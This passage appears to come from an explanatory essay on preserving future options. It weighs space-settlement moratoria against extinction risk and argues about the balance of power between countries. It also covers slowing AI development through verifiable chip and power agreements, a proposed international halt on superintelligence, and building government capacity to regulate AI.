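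Ord's estimate implies that little would be lost through the delay itself. But if independent settlements would protect humanity from extinction, a long ban on settlement would prolong its exposure to risks on Earth. Suppose the risk of extinction on Earth is 0.1% a century and settlements would halve it. Waiting a century would then lower the chance of survival by about 0.05 percentage points. A ban on ownership that still allowed people to live in space would avoid most of this added risk.

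Whether delay preserves a fair choice also depends on the balance of power. If two countries are equal today but one is far ahead in 20 years, a moratorium postpones the division of the galaxy until the leader can dictate it. This is Forethought's argument for early deals. Delay and early deals are compatible if governments agree early on each side's minimum share but leave open how the shares may be used. That would protect the weaker side, although a government with a guaranteed share might later refuse to let anyone else influence how it uses that share.

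### Slowing AI development

A slower intelligence explosion would delay many irreversible decisions at once, including those about space. MacAskill thinks most political leaders would want this if the alternative were an economy that doubled every six months, since people already in power rarely want to gamble on a new world order. But a country could secretly speed up, and improvements in software are hard to police. He suggests agreements on visible things, such as how many chips or power stations each country builds in a year, so that each side could check on the other and respond.

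*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published later in 2025, proposes a stricter halt. Since governments are unlikely to adopt it soon, the paper sets out stages that would lead up to the full agreement.

One country's delay does little to preserve anybody's options if others keep developing AI. A general slowdown would do more, and would probably make survival more likely if people used the time for safety research. But slowing down could reduce the chance of survival if only the more careful countries did it and a careless one took the lead, or if AI would soon have removed some other danger.

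In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments build the ability to regulate AI before deciding on most of the rules. Governments would protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release, write legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and require companies to report on their systems. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. These measures would leave more choices open than a detailed law passed now, but they wouldn't themselves stop a company from deploying something dangerous next month. They also depend on future officials using their new powers well, so it would make sense to give the powers an expiry date and make the reporting requirements permanent.
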